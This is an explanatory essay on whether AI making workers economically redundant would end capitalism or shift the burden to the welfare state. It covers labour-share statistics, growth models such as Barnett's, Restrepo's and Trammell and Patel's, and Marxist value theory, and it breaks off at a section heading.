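# If AI makes workers economically redundant, does capitalism collapse or does the welfare state carry the load?

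## What is being disputed

Most adults live on their own wages, the wages of someone in their household, or a pension based on past wages. Artificial intelligence has revived the old question of what happens when machines can do the work for less than it costs a person to live. People disagree about whether AI could do so much that the owners of firms would no longer need employees, and about what would follow if it did. Some expect capitalism to collapse, some expect it to survive for the benefit of its owners, and others expect only a larger welfare bill, which taxes on those owners could pay.

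Capital means everything productive other than human work, including machines, buildings, software, chips and AI systems. Capitalism is an economy of private ownership, markets and production for profit, in which most people have so far lived from wages. People disagree about whether wages are essential to it. The Critic's *Will capitalism end capitalism?*, an essay by a professed believer in free markets, treats the bargain "I work, I get paid, I live" as the foundation of the system, so the end of wages would by definition be the end of capitalism. If private ownership and profit are the core instead, capitalism could continue with hardly any employees. Part of the dispute about "collapse" is therefore about what "capitalism" means. The rest is about factual questions, namely whether firms could still make profits and find customers, and what everyone other than their owners would live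 on.

### How income reaches people

A bakery uses the money from selling bread to pay wages to its bakers, interest to its lenders, rent to its landlord and taxes to the state. It also sets some aside to replace the oven when it wears out, and its owners keep the rest as profit. So people get wages for working, and interest, rent or profit for owning assets. They also get money from the state, which pays out part of what it collects in taxes on both kinds of income.

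Employees receive about half of US income, but owners do not receive all of the rest. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (DiSalvo and York, 2026), by two economists at the Tax Foundation, a US research group, breaks down gross domestic income for the second quarter of 2026. This is the total that people, firms and governments earn from the country's production. Of each dollar, employees received 50.4 cents, of which 41.5 were wages and salaries and 8.9 were benefits. Interest, rents and profits after corporate tax came to nearly 17 cents, including 3.6 cents of rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. People who run their own businesses or partnerships got 6.7 cents. Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software took nearly 17 cents more, and governments collected 7.0 cents in taxes on production and imports and 2.8 cents in corporate income tax.

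The welfare state, which comes on top of this division, consists of the taxes, cash benefits and public services that give people an income, or its equivalent, apart from their current wage. According to Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025), it insures people against unemployment, old age and ill health, and together with trade unions it passed some of the gains from technology on to workers. This insurance works because most people still earn a wage at any one time, so supporting a majority without wages would be a different task.

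### Why published labour shares differ

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part paid to owners. Both figures turn up constantly in arguments about AI, and they can look incompatible. Here are four US labour shares for the same quarter, the second of 2026:

| Pay included | Measured against | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' wages and salaries | Gross domestic income | 41.5% |
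| Employees' wages, salaries and benefits | Gross domestic income | 50.4% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay and benefits | Private income after depreciation and taxes | 68.3% |

The 52.8% figure is from the official series, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026); the others are DiSalvo and York's. Gross domestic income should in theory equal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, so wages and salaries as a share of GDP will be close to the figure in the top row. The measure in the second row made news in December 2026. It had fallen to 49.6% by the third quarter, which, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*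 (2026), puts the country on track for its first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

Estimates of the labor share differ partly because they cover different parts of the economy. The Bureau's guide, *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, explains that the official series leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and private households. Self-employment income is harder to deal with, because nobody can observe how much of a plumber's income is pay for plumbing and how much is a return on the van. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein recalls that his own small income as a freelance musician felt like earnings, not profits.

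The Bureau assumes that the self-employed pay themselves the average hourly compensation of employees, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that this remainder grew from less than a fifth of business owners' income in 1990 to about half today, so part of the fall in the official labour share comes from the assumption. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates* instead matched each self-employed American with employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, and found a labour share 2.5 percentage points higher.

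The problem is far larger in countries where many people farm or trade for themselves. *Getting Income Shares Right* found that a common calculation, which undercounts such people, gives labour shares from about 0.05 to about 0.80. The International Labour Organization therefore adds the labour income of the self-employed to employees' compensation before dividing by GDP. This makes its series, republished in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), safer for comparing countries.

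The trend in labour's share of income also depends on how it is measured. US employees received about 69% of private income after depreciation and taxes in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in 2026. The 2026 share is far below the peak but not a record low. Bernstein also cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attributing about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share since 2000 to owners relabelling their pay as profit to cut their taxes.

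Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. According to Bernstein, the labour share's growth rate equals pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. If real pay rises 1% in a year while output per hour rises 3%, a labour share of 50% drops to about 49%.

### Two centuries of the same fear

The English economist David Ricardo once believed that machinery benefited every class. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817, he withdrew that opinion as far as workers were concerned and gave an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him a £2,000 profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so his capital and profit are unchanged. But once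 he has spent the profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages, and the labour that the other £7,500 used to employ has become, in Ricardo's word, redundant. Ricardo thought new savings would in time hire many of these people back, and he opposed discouraging machinery, partly because machines "cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

John Maynard Keynes gave the fear its modern name, technological unemployment, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote that it arises when we find ways of saving labour faster than we find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", predicted living standards four to eight times higher within a century, and suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, was more pessimistic. His Scientific American article *The Distribution of Work and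 Income* (1982) argued that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over muscular work, and that without new income policies people would "starve in Paradise". US unemployment was above 10% when it appeared. Timothy Taylor, who quotes the article at length in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), points out that unemployment then fell and spent long stretches at 5.5% or lower, although inequality did rise, as Leontief had also expected.

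So the alarm has a poor record, but AI has revived it because AI can do some of the work that displaced workers moved into after earlier waves of automation. As Liu describes it, older automation replaced mechanical work in fields and factories and mostly spared the professions, and "learn to code" became standard advice to anyone at risk. Language models, the software behind chatbots, write code, and the Critic's essay adds that a new occupation offers no refuge if the same technology can do that too. Under full automation, machines could do essentially all paid work, including physical work, and Ricardo's remark about the assistance of men would no longer hold. Some arguments about capitalism's future depend on full automation, while others require much less. The OBR (2026), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, also discusses AI, the labour share and tax receipts in its long-term revenue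 projections.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

"Redundant" can describe three conditions, which can occur separately. A person is *replaceable* if a machine can do their job. They are *economically redundant* if their work can no longer earn a wage they could live on, because machines do it more cheaply. They are *dispensable* if neither owners nor the state depend on them for anything, including work, purchases, taxes, military service or votes.

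A worker can be replaceable and still have a job. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with numbers, using a comparison between workers and horses that Leontief favoured. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but a farmer with three acres to plough still gains by giving the horse one of them, because that frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. Many economists rely on this principle, called comparative advantage, when they say that people will always have something useful to do. But if 10 ton-miles sell for less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

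AI could also lower the cost of living, the human equivalent of a horse's upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this did not prevent the horse's decline, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak. However, in the discussion beneath the essay, its author concedes that AI might lower people's living costs much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, and that this weakens the analogy.

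Whether people are dispensable depends more on their power than on their wages. Leontief remarked that "horses don't vote", which is why their replacement caused no political problem. A retired teacher earns no wage, yet politicians want her vote and shops want her pension. Servants are in the reverse position. Ricardo reasoned that labourers must want the rich to spend their money on servants rather than furniture, because keeping servants adds to the demand for labour. A servant earns a living and so is not economically redundant, but is still dispensable, because the master's income comes from elsewhere and would not fall if he dismissed all his servants.

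Who owns the machines also matters. Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family whose wage income, at the going hourly rate, had barely grown in fifty years and might even have shrunk. They lived far better than before because they owned their machines. Taylor objects that roughly nine in ten of their neighbours had left farming in the meantime.

### Four outcomes, and how they overlap

The dispute is among four predictions of what would happen if large numbers of people became economically redundant. The first, which derives from Karl Marx's view that profit comes from wage labour, is that profit becomes impossible. The second and more familiar prediction is that sales collapse because people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. The third is that capitalism continues for the owners of capital, who trade with one another while everyone else lives on whatever the owners choose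 to give them. The fourth is that the welfare state grows, with taxes on capital replacing the lost wages.

Writers often slide from one of these to another. The Critic's essay asks who will buy the products once wages are gone, and a few paragraphs later warns of "digital feudalism" under the companies that own the AI. The two are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can buy anything, those companies would have little income with which to dominate anyone.

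An invented economy makes the overlaps easier to see. Total income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and there are no taxes. AI then doubles total income to 200 while wages fall to 20, so owners receive 180. If the state does nothing, capitalism continues, but only the owners benefit. If the state instead takes 40 from the owners, 22% of their income, and gives it to the workers, the workers are back at 60 and can buy what they bought before. The owners keep 140, three and a half times what they started with. The welfare state has then carried the load, but the owners have still received the entire gain from AI. Profit is possible here, and whether total sales hold up depends on what the owners do with their 140.

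The politics look quite different if AI does not raise total income. If wages fall to 20 while total income stays at 100, owners receive 80, and the state must take half of that to restore workers' previous income. Owners are then left with 40, no more than they had before AI, so they have strong reason to resist. How much AI adds to output therefore matters as much as how output is divided.

People disagree about four questions. The first is whether AI is making workers economically redundant or has so far only moved them between jobs. The second is what falling wages would do to tax revenue, since a state that relies on taxing wage earners would lose money just as more people needed its support. The third is whether governments could tax the returns to capital heavily enough to fill the gap. Ricardo warned that capital would go abroad if a country denied it the best return. The fourth is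 whether, if the money is there, people with no work to withhold could force anyone to share it.

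## The argument that capital will stop needing workers

Owners of capital have always had to share income with workers, because a factory with nobody to run it earns nothing. The argument that AI could end this changes one assumption in the standard economic theory of growth, that machines need people. Several economists who make this argument agree that automation has been good for wages so far.

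### Hammers and hands

In a workshop with ten carpenters and five hammers, a sixth hammer is worth a lot because half the carpenters have nothing to work with. A twentieth hammer is worth almost nothing, but an eleventh carpenter would have a spare hammer to use. So as the owner accumulates hammers, each hammer earns less and each carpenter earns more. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers and hands to explain why inequality from capital accumulation has tended to correct itself, since the rich push up wages when they accumulate capital.

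How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap people for machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machinery and firms respond by using 20% more machinery per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1, meaning that accumulating capital lowers the capital share, and gross substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that it raises the share. The standard formula for an economy in which σ stays constant is

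Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a constant that sets how much weight capital has. If firms compete, each worker and each machine earns what the last one hired adds to output. It follows that

capital income ÷ labour income = (a/(1−a)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Start with owners receiving a third of income and workers two thirds, which is a ratio of 0.5, and raise capital per worker (K/L) a hundredfold. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and the capital share to about 0.5%. With σ = 2 the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and the capital share to about 83%. The same formula also gives output and wages:

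| σ | Capital share after the change | Output per worker | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times as high | unchanged |

Workers are better off with σ = 2 than with σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, output per worker can never rise by more than half, because people soon have more machines than they can use. At σ = 2, workers get only a sixth of the income, but the economy is sixteen times larger, so their wage quadruples. Labour's share of income can therefore fall while wages rise. In this formula, wages never fall as capital accumulates, though they may stand still.

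### Why Piketty may have been early

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This widens income inequality without limit only if capital's share of income holds up as capital accumulates. Piketty thought that it did and that σ had been above 1 for centuries. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

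Their evidence about the past is strong. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% while capital per worker grew enormously. It avoided the collapse shown in the first row of the table because inventions kept raising what each worker could do. An invention that lets one carpenter do the work of two has the same effect as a second carpenter, so effective labour grew roughly in step with capital. Trammell and Patel compare this to spending on left and right shoes, which stays in proportion because people need both. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States.

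The direction of invention also counts against Piketty. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Yet inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And if capital could already grow without more labour, growth would keep accelerating as technology improved, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

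Piketty's evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income dipped at the same time. If capital and labor were complements, that share should have risen. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and the economist Matthew Rognlie finds that capital's share and the ratio of capital to output moved in opposite directions once one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

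Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the capital share in American nonfarm business has reached 44%, and the official labour share of 52.8% for mid-2026 implies more than 47%. That doesn't prove that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1, since new technology can also raise the capital share by letting machines do tasks that people used to do.

### When machines build machines

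Past estimates of σ describe machines that needed people. Trammell and Patel claim that AI and robots eventually won't, but no product is yet made without human work. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell looked at the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, including the work of making the machines that make them, and found that capital receives only about half of the value.

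Now suppose robots can do every job in the chain. A robot working full time can build A new robots a year, a fraction s of all robot time goes into building robots, and a fraction δ of the robots wear out each year. The number of robots then grows at a rate of sA − δ. If each robot can make one copy of itself a year, half of robot time goes into copying, and 30% wear out, the stock grows by 20% a year, or about sixfold in a decade. This growth rate doesn't depend on the number of workers. Because robots don't need workers to operate them, each new robot is as useful as the last, and labour's share of income heads towards zero as the robots multiply.

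In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts it will reach 100%. People build a machine only if it earns enough to cover depreciation plus a return for waiting, and he puts that return at 3–5% a year. AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. A machine would then have to earn about a third of its price every year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital owners receiving 70% or 80% of income.

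The formula partly supports him. With σ = 2 and the starting shares used above, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a third of its starting level. If capital starts by earning 12% a year before depreciation, the floor is 4%, which is less than the 5–10% a year at which ordinary equipment has typically worn out. So unlimited accumulation requires both easy substitution and machines that other machines can make very cheaply.

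Obsolescence may be a weaker brake than this suggests, however. Old chips become obsolete because new ones do more for the money, so the force that raises depreciation also raises what new machines can earn. And if owners ended up with 80%, labour's share would still have fallen a long way, although wages could be higher than before, as they are in the table when σ is 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, is blunter and sees little point in asking how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has fully replaced labour. (He also doubts that people would still own the capital in such a world.)

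### How wages could fall

In everything so far, wages rise or stand still. For them to fall, machines must be close to perfect substitutes for people, and there must be a shortage of something that both need. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that both conditions are likely to hold eventually. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, he means technology that can replace human workers in all labour, including physical work and any kinds of work that do not exist yet. Deploying AGI then has the same effect as adding workers. His formula is

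Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L counts both people and AGIs, K is other capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is proportional to output per worker, Y/L.

As an invented example, let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. If AGI multiplies the workforce tenfold before anyone can build more roads and factories, wages fall by 60%. Barnett thinks a sudden fall is possible because the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. If other capital then also grows tenfold, wages recover to 21% below where they began. The remaining loss comes from the fixed supply of land.

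Better technology could make up for it. In this example, A would have to rise by 26%. AGI could do research too, so Barnett finds it plausible that technology will improve fast enough for many years. But he expects it to fall behind eventually, because innovation has physical limits. Even 1% productivity growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, further growth in the AGI population makes land and energy scarcer and lowers wages.

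Wages could also fall below subsistence. When all workers are human, wages can't stay that low, because people would die and the survivors' labour would become scarcer. If machines can do all the same work, the floor on wages is the cost of the energy the machines run on, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are his personal judgments, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. He remains broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people might live on investments, government support or charity instead.

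According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was the scarce factor before industrialisation, and wages stayed near subsistence. Labour then became scarce, and its average returns grew to about twenty times subsistence level. Once AGI can do the work, there is no particular reason for labour to be the scarce factor.

It is much harder to say how soon land will matter. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise. If c is 0.05 in Barnett's formula, the tenfold expansion of labour and capital lowers wages by only 11%, which fairly modest technological progress would offset. But the formula holds land's share constant. If machines can't easily do without land and energy, that share will climb as machines multiply, and wages will fall faster. Trammell and Patel expect land's share to approach 100% eventually,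 if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

A fixed resource can also hurt workers when machines can't do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, so some tasks always remain for people. If a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. Without the fixed resource, wages can grow indefinitely if enough tasks are always left to people.

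### An economy that would not miss its workers

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages and a harsher one about labour's share of income. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind takes a finite amount of computing power ("compute") to replicate. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are probably examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests this may include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

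Compute grows without limit in the model, and the number of people does not. The economy therefore ends up automating all the bottleneck work, although it may leave some supplementary work to people. Leaving that remaining work aside, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is now the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, people and computers made each other more productive. In this formula their contributions simply add up. A worker earns the value of the compute that it would take to replace them. People in the remaining supplementary jobs earn less than that, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

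Labour's share of income then cannot exceed H/(Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, or roughly 10^25 to 10^28 for eight billion people. He puts the present capacity of the world's computers at 10^21, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. At that level labour's share would be practically zero. But compute would have to grow at least several thousandfold just to match the human total.

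Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would earn what they used to earn. If they could earn more there than outside, a competitive economy would already have arranged for people to work that way, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. In the terms used earlier, people in Restrepo's world are not economically redundant on average, because they can still earn a living, but economic growth no longer depends on them. He observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas hardly anyone would notice in his AGI world.

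The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy could also use, because the zone would have to match the price paid there. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AGI would help expand such resources. He adds that even if it did not, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that "we" own the land as well as our labour. But most people own little land, so that total could easily rise while the income of someone who has only a wage falls.

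In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same problem about scarce materials such as rare earth minerals. They also question whether today's workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, but moving from today's partial automation to full automation could affect workers quite differently. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI became powerful enough, workers might not even be paid the value of what they add to output.

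Individual workers could also suffer sudden losses while the total rises. If firms automate a task as soon as software can do it, the workers whose skill was the last obstacle to automation will have been highly paid because they were scarce, and they will lose that pay all at once. If firms have to wait for enough compute, the change will be gradual.

### Work that only people can do

Everything above assumes that machines can do all essential work. If a single essential task remained beyond them, workers could keep a large share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a version of this argument based on the observation that physical skills that are easy for people have been hard for machines. In its model, output depends on cognitive and physical work, and physical work has a fixed weight β. If an essential physical task can never be automated, labour's share of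 income settles at β however much compute there is. With a β of 0.3, for example, workers would keep 30% of income.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), partly a reply to Restrepo, argues that the bottleneck is checking AI's work. AI agents could produce enormous amounts of unverified work, some of which would look useful while damaging the economy. People would still be needed to set goals, check the results and accept liability.

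These arguments hold only if the bottleneck is permanent, and full automation rules that out. Checking is work too, and an AI that checked more reliably than a person would leave people only the legal responsibility. Governments could require a person to hold that responsibility, but the job would then depend on a law rather than a shortage of ability. Trammell and Patel point out that a bottleneck gives people a reason to remove it. If labour keeps a positive share of a growing economy, wages rise without limit, and so does the profit from building a machine that can do the last human task. If that machine can be built at any price, building it eventually becomes profitable. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a scarce resource keeps labour from being scarce even though people always have tasks left.

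The bottleneck argument is much stronger for the years before full automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer-vision tasks that machines could already do. The study estimated that hiring people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do but not a living wage, as the replacement of horses by tractors showed. Barnett makes the same point about AGI, and in Restrepo's model nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

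Restrepo explains why people would not keep some essential tasks to themselves if compute keeps growing. Suppose machines did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. Output from the machines' half would grow year after year while output from the human half stayed the same, so it would be better to move some machines into the human half. A small country that trades with a huge one is in a similar position, because the huge country makes both goods and sets their prices.

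The argument therefore holds only if compute has so many valuable uses that replacing a person costs more than the person needs to live on. Hiring people must also stay cheap and easy, which may not last. Patel suggested to Trammell that factories and offices built around AI would run thousands of times faster than human thought, with machines communicating in forms that people can't read. Trammell agreed and added that a person might do one step in ten so slowly or badly that the whole product suffered. An employer might then turn down even a person who offered to work for nothing.

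### Customers who want a person

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human being to do them. Many people would not pay to watch robots play football, however well they played. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls such work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality in it. He argues that as AI makes manufactured goods cheap, people become richer in real terms, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on human attention. He cites research attributing over three quarters of past shifts between sectors, such as the move from farming to services, to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

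Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when they learned it was the only copy, and an AI-made print only 21% more. This suggests that people think AI work can always be copied. But art buyers care unusually much about who made the work, so the result is weak evidence of how much people will pay for a human insurance adviser.

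Trammell gives the most favourable version of this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), before arguing against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra unit adds less than the last. If L stays at 1, people spend 9% of their budget on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machines could do almost everything and people would still earn nearly all the income, because more machine-made goods would add almost nothing to anyone's satisfaction.

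His main objection is that the list of machine-made goods keeps growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of that spending. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up about 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages less than 0.6%. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

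Trammell adds that services performed by people take time as well as money. A three-hour play competes with whatever else a person could do in those hours, and someone with better machine-made entertainment might decline even a free ticket. Other things that machines cannot make plentiful, such as beaches and historical artefacts, will also compete for people's money. Military power could also absorb a large share of spending, because its value depends on having more than one's rivals.

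Imas replies that care and education are far bigger than the performing arts. Together with hospitality and other relational work, they employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also thinks machines replaced artisans in the past because most customers were too poor to pay for handmade goods. He accepts that labour's overall share of income may fall, and claims only that a substantial part of the economy will still employ people. Trammell responds in the comments on Imas's essay that rich people have always spent more on human services than poor people, yet performers still don't receive a noticeable share of income even though society as a whole has grown richer.

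I find Trammell's history persuasive for performers but less so for care, where nobody has yet offered customers a machine that does the whole job. The human-preference argument can hold even under full automation, because some customers may still want a person when a machine has all the same abilities. But for it to hold, demand for human company must grow faster than demand for everything machines will ever invent, and customers must have money to spend, which by then would come mostly from owning capital.

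### New kinds of work

Imas notes that six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. Past automation eliminated tasks, but it also made people richer, and they spent the money on things that needed new kinds of work.

But new occupations protect workers only while machines can't do them, as the Critic's essay pointed out. Barnett's definition of AGI includes tasks that nobody has invented yet, so under that definition machines would do new tasks from the start. New tasks could still support wages if machines took several years to learn each one and new ones arrived fast enough to employ the people who had lost old ones. Workers would then earn a premium on each new task until machines learned it. Under full automation that delay disappears, and the only new jobs left for people are those in which customers want a person.

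## The argument that capitalism cannot survive without wage labour

Most economists who think machines could take over all paid work expect the owners of those machines to get very rich. Marxists have long had a reason to expect the opposite. Karl Marx argued that profit comes from work that workers are not paid for, so an economy without workers would have no profit. Other writers also expect capitalism to break down, but for reasons that do not depend on Marx's theory of value.

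### Profit as unpaid work

Marx measured the value of a good by the labour it takes to produce it. As a machine wears out, it passes the value of the labour that went into building it on to the goods it makes. If it costs $100 and makes 1,000 items, it adds ten cents to each. But an employer buys a worker's capacity to work, and she can add more value than her wages cost. In Liu's example, she adds $10 and receives $4, which leaves $6 for the employer. Marx called the $6 surplus value and thought all profit came from it.

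Competition pushes firms to replace workers with machinery, since the first to cut its costs can undersell the rest. Suppose a firm spends 50 on machines and materials and 50 on wages, and its workers add 100 of value. Surplus value is then 50 on an outlay of 100, so the rate of profit is 50%. If the firm later spends 200 on machines and materials for the same workers, the rate falls to 20%. Marx expected this to happen across the economy and called it the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. Owners can resist it by keeping more of what workers add, but with 200 spent on machines and materials, they would have to pay the workers nothing to get back to 50%. With 1,000 spent, even unpaid workers would yield only 10%. With no workers, there would be no profit at all.

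In an 1858 notebook passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines", Marx followed a similar thought to its end. Firms keep cutting the labour time that goes into goods, yet labour time is what measures the value of those goods. Once production depends mainly on accumulated knowledge, which he called the "general intellect", an economy that runs on exchanging labour time should break down. Mason, in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, considers this the only coherent model of breakdown in Marx's work, although he notes that Marx dropped the idea while writing *Capital*. (Paul Mason is a British journalist whose own version of the argument comes later.)

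The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel put the claim most starkly in *Late Capitalism*, published in the early 1970s. Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* quotes him as saying that automation had brought capitalism to its "absolute inner limit". He meant that total surplus value shrinks as people leave production, which is worse for owners than a falling rate of profit on a growing total. But in his next sentence, which Social Theory Applied quotes, he concludes that automation therefore cannot spread to all production, so he was predicting a limit to automation as well as an end to capitalism.

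The German theorist Robert Kurz thought capitalism was already nearing its limit. From the 1980s he argued that microelectronics removes more labour from production than cheaper goods and new markets can bring back. In his view the total amount of value was shrinking, and credit and financial speculation were hiding the decline.

Factories with almost no workers do make money, and a reader asked the Socialist Standard, a British Marxist magazine, how that could be. *Cooking the Books 2* explains it using Marx's average rate of profit. Owners move their capital to wherever it earns most, which evens out returns, so firms end up sharing the surplus value in proportion to their capital. If two factories each have 100 of capital, and one has workers who produce 40 of surplus value while the other has no workers, each factory earns 20. A profitable factory without workers is therefore no evidence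 against Marx's theory, which only a whole economy without workers would test.

### Dmitriev's machines

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy without wage labour in 1898. Nuti's *V. K. Dmitriev* explains that, in Dmitriev's theory, profit requires production to yield more of some product than it uses up, whether or not people do the work. If everything else depends on that product, competition brings the same rate of profit to the other industries.

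Suppose 100 robots spend a year building robots. They make 20 and 10 wear out, so the owner has 110 at the end and has earned 10%. Suppose some robots bake bread instead. An owner will switch a robot to baking only if a year's loaves are worth at least the 0.2 of a robot that it could have built. The robot loses 0.1 of its value to wear, so baking also earns 10%. If half of the 100 robots build replacements and half bake, the number of robots stays constant and the owners make a yearly profit of bread worth ten robots, which they can eat or sell, without anyone working.

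Dmitriev added that machines must earn a rate of profit at least as high as any method using human labour would. If owners could earn 12% by hiring people at the going wage, and machines earned less, they would hire people.

His contemporary Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky went further and rejected both of Marx's collapse theories, the falling rate of profit and stagnation (Burlamaqui, 2025, *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*).

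Dmitriev also concluded that profit has no special relationship to human labour. Nuti calls this a "splendid non sequitur", because although owners can profit without exploiting anyone in an economy without workers, owners who do employ people may still be exploiting them. The objection is sound, but it does not change the result that the robot owners earn a 10% profit.

Marx measured value by labour, so if no labour goes into making robots, the robots and everything they make have no value in his accounting. The rate of profit is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

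Some Marxists respond that people have a power that machines lack. In Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright defends Marx by appealing to the unique "causal powers" of human beings. He needs such a difference because, as he concedes, one could equally well measure an economy's costs in oil or corn and speak of "surplus oil value". Another Marxist, in Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), criticises him for repeating mainstream economists' complaint that Marx merely defined labour as the source of value. Wright's defence is also hard to sustain under full automation, since machines would then have every power that production needs. A difference between people and machines might still matter morally, but it would not lower the owners' return.

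### Okishio's theorem and the replies

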